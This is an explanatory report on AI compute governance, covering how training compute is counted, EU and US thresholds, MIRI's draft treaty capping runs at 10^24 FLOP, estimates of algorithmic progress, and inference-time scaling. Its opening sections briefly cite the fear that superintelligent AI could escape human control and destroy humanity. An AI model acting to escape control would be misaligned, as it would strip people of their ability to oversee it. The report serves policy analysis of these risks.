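# Why a cap on training compute does not stop AI progress: data, reinforcement learning environments and inference compute

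## What does a cap on training compute count, and why do people propose one?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and a cap would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set number. So far such caps exist only as proposals. Most of the people who propose them fear that AI systems more capable than humans will escape human control. They chose to limit compute because, for most of the past decade, larger training runs have produced more capable models.

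### How a language model is made and used

The proposals mainly concern language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next.

Developers begin with pre-training. They feed the model a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently, but it is a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

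Post-training makes this raw model useful by further adjusting its parameters. One method is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training produces "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

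Inference comes next, when the finished model is run and its parameters no longer change. Every answer still uses computation, and a long answer uses more than a short one, but this computation is not part of training.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number of operations a computer performs per second. A cap in FLOP limits the total, so a developer with slow chips faces the same limit as one with fast chips but takes longer to reach it.

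A simple rule gives the total for pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. The rule leaves out some smaller operations, but it is usually close enough for policy purposes.

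For example, DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the compute calculation uses the smaller number. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or 3.3 trillion trillion operations. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to stop the same run after about 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of its data.

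Inference needs only the first 2 of those 6 operations. For DeepSeek-V3, that is roughly 74 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes, a tiny fraction of the compute used in the training run. The total grows with more users and longer answers, but a training cap does not count it.

### Why compute came to stand for capability

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured their cross-entropy loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported that loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew, and that some of these curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about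 11%. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best use of a compute budget was to train on roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. (By that recipe a run of exactly 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.) Developers could now forecast a model's loss before training it. Loss is an average over all text and does not show which skills a model will have, but models with lower loss generally did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning too. Compute therefore became a stand-in for capability, though the curves only describe what happens when the training method and the kind of data stay the same.

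That condition held fairly well when the European Union was drafting its AI law. Pre-training then took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to an article that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Developers used more compute to train larger models on more data, and the models got better. According to the same article, the proxy has been "steadily breaking down" since then, as developers rely more on other techniques.

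### Caps and thresholds

Some laws already include FLOP figures, but none of the laws described here contains a cap. A cap bans all training runs above a set amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier treaty draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, uses the term in this sense. A compute threshold is much milder, because a developer may exceed it by any amount but then takes on duties such as testing, reporting or publishing a safety plan.

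The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission text, consolidated at 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is one criterion for whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

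Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that dozens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July text.

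California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. *California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA's unofficial copy of the Californian statute, defines a "frontier model" by that figure, and the New York State Senate's bill text for the amended RAISE Act uses the same definition. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the statute book entry, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). In both states, developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue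 must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that California's bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages the risks, and can then train a model of any size.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty with a long commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty is addressed first to the United States and China, with other countries to follow. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence,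 which the draft defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to give such a system safe goals, and that learning how may take decades. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even this is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology.

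The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report it in advance to a new international technical body, hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the banned thresholds.

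| FLOP | What the figure marks |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring above this |
| 10^23 | Draft treaty: ban on larger post-training runs. EU: one sign of a general-purpose model |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty: ban on all larger training runs |
| 3×10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4×10^24 | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 |
| 5×10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights |
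| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | California and New York: frontier model |

The main ban applies above 10^24 FLOP, a limit deliberately set below what developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that amount by their estimate (3×10^24 FLOP). They do not expect a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to be dangerous under 2025 training methods, but those methods will improve, so the limit needs a margin below the point where models become dangerous. Nobody knows where that point is, and they argue that setting the limit too high could do irreparable damage. These are good reasons for a low limit, but they don't single out 10^24 over, say, 3×10^23 or 3×10^24, and the commentary describes the figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

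The draft treaty has a separate limit on post-training because of models that already exist. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights (the parameter values) of many of them for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those files, but the authors think one can stop people from making large changes to them, so they set the post-training limit at 10^23 FLOP. However, the draft defines post-training as any training run that follows a model's pre-training, so the limit also covers new models. Read literally, this makes the treaty considerably stricter on reinforcement learning than its headline figure suggests. A laboratory that trained a new model well within the main limit would still break the rule if it then spent 2×10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning.

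The lower limit, 10^22 FLOP, is based on what a small amount of hardware can do. Sixteen H100s, the NVIDIA chips the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they deliver 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident, and someone cheating with 16 hidden chips would need two years to reach the upper one. Training DeepSeek-V3 on those chips would take more than six years. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have also appeared harmless so far. Under the draft, monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also show the technical body how much models were improving at a given size, which would help it decide when to lower the limits.

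Treaties have set limits below the existing maximum before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships. A numerical limit leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "dangerous AI". The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 used such a limit, capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps all three figures. It also cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4. Those models used at least ten times as much training compute as the proposed ban would allow. Adopting the ban would have meant halting all frontier training, which is the proposal's goal.

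### The case for compute as the measure

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained. If the fear is that a model may be uncontrollable, testing it after training is too late. Training compute, however, can be estimated beforehand, because a developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens in advance. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives roughly the number of operations the run will use.

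Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a global "pause button" for large training runs, also argue that evaluations can only detect dangers that somebody has thought of. A compute limit doesn't require a list of dangers, because it restricts something that every frontier model has needed in large amounts. Epoch AI doubts that compute measures ability well, but grants that auditors can check the figure afterwards and that it is comparable across companies. It considers compute most useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, which calls for a threshold more than a cap.

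Chips are also easier to control than software, which can be copied for free and sent across borders unseen. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors, most of which come through a very narrow supply chain. According to MIRI, NVIDIA designs them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues judge that size and power consumption would reveal a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty builds on this with detailed rules for tracking and inspecting chips.

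The argument for a compute cap weakens as dangerous models need fewer chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit obsolete, and suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. How quickly the panel would have to act depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, which researchers express in two related ways.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

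The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise performance by the same amount. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and it solves 40% of the problems on some test. The developer then removes the worst of the training data and trains again with the same compute, and the new model solves 50%. If reaching 50% with the old data would have taken 5×10^24 FLOP, removing that data has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. These factors are convenient, but the same change can have a gain of 5 on a mathematics test and no benefit on translation, and a gain measured on small models may shrink or grow on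 large ones.

Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by all the efficiency gained since a reference year. The treaty proposal cites a historical trend from the same study, in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that pace continued under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a legal run at the limit would have an effective compute of 3×10^24 FLOP after one year, about the size of the DeepSeek-V3 run, and 9×10^24 after two. Shortly afterwards it would pass 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

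As training methods improve, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3×10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two to keep models from becoming more capable. In a little over four years, a model that once needed 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^22, which 16 H100s can supply in a week, and inspectors would have more trouble detecting such a small run. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if nothing interrupts this trend, so their proposed treaty restricts research on training methods as well as training itself.

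A cap on training compute therefore still allows developers to make AI more capable in several ways. They can look for better training methods, data and reinforcement learning environments, which get more ability out of the operations the cap allows. They can also use more compute to run a model after training, which the cap does not count.

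## How much AI progress has come from something other than larger training runs?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also cites an estimate that, because training methods are improving, developers need between two and six times less compute each year to reach the same performance. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 15. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about 40% of that growth (log 3 divided by log 15). The share is 30% with the report's lowest efficiency figure and 53% with its highest.

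These shares come from years without a cap on training compute. How much of the improvement in methods would continue under a cap depends on how fast methods have been improving, which researchers dispute, and on whether the gains appear only in ever larger training runs.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it by comparing models from different years. They estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods. That remainder usually includes the effect of better training data, because few records make it possible to separate the two.

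Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, describes two ways to measure progress that doesn't come from larger training runs. One is to pick a level of ability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. This often relies on a handful of models, so the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly rate would imply an implausible 244-million-fold gain in a year.

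The other way is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in the 2024 study behind the threefold figure in MIRI's treaty proposal. They began with a scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants that describe how loss falls as the model and its dataset grow. The study let each parameter and each token count for slightly more every year, and estimated the yearly rates that best fit the data.

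*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The paper also gives two similar measurements. In image classification, the compute needed halved every 9 months. The price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a hard science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

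If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a run at a legal cap of 10^24 FLOP would match a starting-year run 27 times as large, or 2.7×10^25 FLOP. To keep models from improving, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 3.7×10^22 FLOP over those three years, and 16 H100s at half their top speed could do that much computation in 27 days.

### The dispute over the rate

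The equation in the 2024 study treats all developers in a given year as equally good, although they clearly aren't. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can distort the result because developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company with excellent methods may train on a modest dataset because its model already beats its rivals, which makes progress look faster than it is. But if the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the equation counts gains from methods as gains from data, and progress looks too slow. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when better methods tended to go with smaller datasets, and at 16.5% when they tended to go with larger ones.

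The 2024 figure may be too high because it relies on a low β. The study's own fit put β at about 0.04, but controlled experiments, which keep the method fixed, put it at about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so if β is nine times too small, the exponential rate is nine times too high, and correcting it would turn a factor of 3 a year into 1.13. Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument, and the 2024 study attributes its low β to the size of the models in its dataset. Still, Ho grants that the objection may be devastating.

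Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around part of this problem by looking at families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Within a family, only compute changes. They also measure ability by test scores where the 2024 study used loss. Any one test is soon too easy to be useful, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

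ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Llama models, made by Meta, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 50, mostly because the three families give different values of k. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the observed progress and methods explain more. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a factor of 20. On the central estimate, ability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, compared with the 0.55 units a year by which the best models actually improved. A gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then take about three and a half years, instead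 of the two it takes at the actual rate.

Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments, as Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Together, the newer recipes and datasets improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Measured separately, the data contributed a factor of 12.0 and the model recipes 3.7. They say their yearly rate is so far below 3 partly because their runs were too small to benefit from some improvements, they left out better tokenizers, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions. They also compared only public datasets, most of them selected from the same web pages, and did not study synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

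Ho's own best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is higher than most of the published estimates because he tries to include post-training, which they mostly leave out. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing OpenAI's models in this way gives a factor of 2 to 5 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

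For a regulator, these differences decide how long a cap lasts.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a 10^24 FLOP run after three years, in starting-year terms | Cap that would hold ability still after three years | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han) | 3.9×10^24 | 2.6×10^23 | 10 |
| 3× (the 2024 study) | 2.7×10^25 | 3.7×10^22 | 4.2 |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.2×10^26 | 4.6×10^21 | 2.6 |
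| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10^27 | 10^21 | 2 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 10 each year, training runs too small to be monitored under MIRI's draft treaty would take two years to match what a run at the treaty's compute cap could do at the start. If it fell by a factor of 1.57 each year, they would take about ten years.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

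The table assumes that a better method multiplies the value of small and large runs by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption is probably wrong.

They started with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement from a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. Most of the individual changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the improvements together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient in these small runs than it was with the LSTM, the network design that the transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and models that use only some of their parameters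 for each token brings the total to about 76. But the 2024 study implies that efficiency rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach an undemanding loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's loss simply falls faster as compute grows. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−p for the old design and as C^−q for the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p, then

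compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

and the advantage keeps growing with the run. Extending their curves gives a gain of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. By 2023, when they put a typical notable run at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the transformer's advantage had reached 352, even with the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised training large models on relatively little data. Switching to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, about 20 tokens per parameter, made little difference at the sizes Kaplan had tested but was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could account for contributed a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied by the gain from the transformer, these factors give a total of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from the transformer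 and the new ratio. Most of the decade's apparently steady progress may therefore have come from two ideas that became more valuable as companies trained larger models.

Under a cap, efficiency gains that come from growing training runs stop when the runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that share the same design, which uses only some of the model's parameters per token. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers. Somebody who extrapolated the 63% to a world with a fixed limit on training compute would therefore predict progress that would not happen.

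A cap of 10^24 FLOP would not undo the gains already made. The cap is about 77 times the 2023 figure that Gundlach and colleagues use, so transformers would keep their large advantage. That advantage would stop growing, and the cap would remove the benefit of any method that only works in larger runs. A new design that helped at 10^24 FLOP would still make models trained within the cap more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term compute limit, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

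The evidence for scale-dependence is thin. The largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a modern model, and Ho points out that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The experiments also did not cover post-training. Ho adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. In their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for scale-dependence and assumed that scale made no difference. The 3× and 6× rows of the table are therefore best read as rates of progress while training runs were growing. Under a cap, the rate would probably be lower unless researchers turned successfully to smaller runs.

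### What OpenAI's losses show

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training losses of its models since GPT-3.5, figures that AI companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, uses them to argue for common limits on AI development based partly on loss. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

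GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. After GPT-4 the loss stayed almost flat, except for GPT-4.5, a much larger model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads the published graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

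The models improved enormously in those years, especially at mathematics and programming, but this measure captures little of what drove the improvement. OpenAI notes that reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its pre-training loss. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If that is right, most of this progress would still have happened under a cap on pre-training alone, set at OpenAI's 2023 level.

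Pre-training then began to improve again, with the loss starting to fall with GPT-5.3 and dropping below 0.8 during 2026. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, which it described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which means it typically assigned the correct token a probability of 47%. Under the 2020 scaling law, which has an exponent of −0.05, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would take about 37 times the compute. However, that exponent comes from web text and could be quite different for code.

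OpenAI attributes the 2026 improvement mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing the research. It does not say how much came from research and how much from compute, so a cap on training compute might have prevented much of the improvement or only a little.

The curve itself may also be misleading, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it generally splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an equally good model has a higher loss per token. Without a correction, the flat stretch could make real improvement in pre-training hard to see. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid the problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has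 suggested doing so for comparisons between companies.

The test set is another weakness. Mowshowitz says OpenAI admits it is small, and it contains only code. OpenAI says code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what it trained them on. Some of the recent fall could also come from more or better code in the training data rather than from general improvement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. But the large gains from post-training don't depend on the curve's exact shape, because they also appear in comparisons between models whose training compute outsiders have estimated.

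### A better model from a smaller run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was clearly better, scoring 2.65 on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than its predecessor.

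Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become the better investment. Until recently, developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods could let developers cut pre-training compute by roughly 90% without losing performance. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the 90% figure a rough estimate, and the exact saving depends on the test.

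OpenAI also had practical reasons to keep the run small. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times the compute of the last, and continuing that trend would have meant about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of that size would have occupied about half of them for three months, while the company also needed them for experiments and for serving its users. The shortage of chips worked a little like a temporary cap on pre-training, and OpenAI found another way to build a better model. (Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It thinks that the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.)

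Other companies made a similar choice. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. One of them was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that scores 2.51 on the same ability scale, 0.91 above GPT-4. With k at 0.168, tripling the compute would raise ability by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18. Larger training runs would explain at most about a fifth of the difference between the two models. The rest came from better data and methods, and from the extra compute o3 uses to reason through each answer.

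### Where training compute still sets the limit

Still, most leading developers kept pursuing larger training runs, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Pursuing larger runs makes sense if better post-training increases the value of pre-training compute rather than replacing it.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found good evidence of progress from sources other than larger training runs in models that anyone can download. They collected scores for about 5,000 models released from 2022 to 2026 and tested over 2,000 more from the same period. Many were versions of the same base models with different post-training. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. This is roughly the best result developers have got from that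 much pre-training, whatever they did afterwards.

On all six tests, the best attainable score rose steadily with compute before levelling off. Compute predicted this score more reliably than it predicted the scores of base models, where a larger run quite often produced a worse model. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, the estimated best score is 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test) and 42% on GPQA (a test of difficult science questions).

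On four of the six tests, the best score at a given amount of compute hardly changed, though it should have risen from year to year if post-training were steadily replacing compute. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves to the models of one period and checked them against the next, and the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of what they expected. This check is limited because most of the periods were only three months long. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, they improve by a factor of only 1.3 in three months, which would hardly shift the curves. In a longer and more convincing comparison, curves fitted to a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025 still marked the upper limit for about 2,400 other models, some released as late as March 2026.

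Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on the hardest level of the MATH test rose from 3% to 94% over the period. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Post-training seems to matter most when a model has to work through a problem. Base models scored far below the best post-trained scores in mathematics but close to them on MMLU-Pro.

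Compute still mattered, even in mathematics. Among the newer models, the best scores improved mainly at the high end of pre-training compute, with little sign of a general rise in smaller runs. This is consistent with the success of the 13-billion-parameter models, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOP. So a cap at that level would probably restrain what models know more than how well they reason. MIRI mainly fears systems that plan better than people do, and the rapid gains in mathematics are more relevant to that fear than the slow gains on knowledge tests.

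*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives compute an even larger role, attributing most of the progress at the frontier to it. Training compute there grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Efficiency varied much more between individual developers, some of which needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. The paper also found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep every legal training run well below today's frontier, and a less efficient developer could then still improve its models a great deal by learning methods that its better competitors already use.

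## How much can a model gain from more computation when it is run?

OpenAI's o3 owes part of its lead over GPT-4 to the computation it uses while answering, which a cap on training compute does not count. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 74 billion FLOP per token, so reading and writing 100 million tokens on a single task would take about two millionths of its training compute. A developer barred from training a larger model can therefore run a permitted one thousands of times longer, at least on a few important tasks.

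On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute have matched larger ones by writing roughly 14 to 25 times as many tokens. More tokens eventually stop helping, at a point that depends on the task, how the developer trained the model, and whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to use more computation when running a model is to let it write more before it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a problem with many steps takes many tokens. The model also reads its own steps back as input, so it can notice and correct mistakes. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026),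 using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80%.

A model can also attempt the same question many times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, lists two common ways to choose among the attempts. In self-consistency, the user takes the most common answer. In best-of-k, a verifier scores all k attempts and the user keeps the highest-scoring one.

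Search applies the same idea to unfinished solutions. The model proposes several next steps, estimates which are promising, and continues only from those. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, searches through thousands of possible positions before each move. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players are in the low 3,000s. Search raised the program from professional level to far above any human without changing its parameters.

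A scaffold lets a model act as an agent that can run programs, read the results, keep notes and try again. An agent that tests its own code finds errors it might never have noticed by thinking longer. A long run eventually produces more text than the model can take in at once, so many scaffolds have the model replace older material with a summary, which is called context compaction.

### Many attempts at one problem

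If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability p of 0.05 of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. For a harder problem, with p at 0.0005, that chance is only 5% in 100 attempts but 99.3% in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore brings another group of harder problems within reach. Brown (2025) found in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. But if a model lacks a fact or an idea that the problem requires, p may be zero, and more attempts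 will not help.

The formula gives only the chance that at least one attempt is right, and that attempt still has to be found. For a computer program with a good set of tests, or a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every attempt with little computation. For a business strategy or a medical diagnosis, checking may be as hard as solving the problem.

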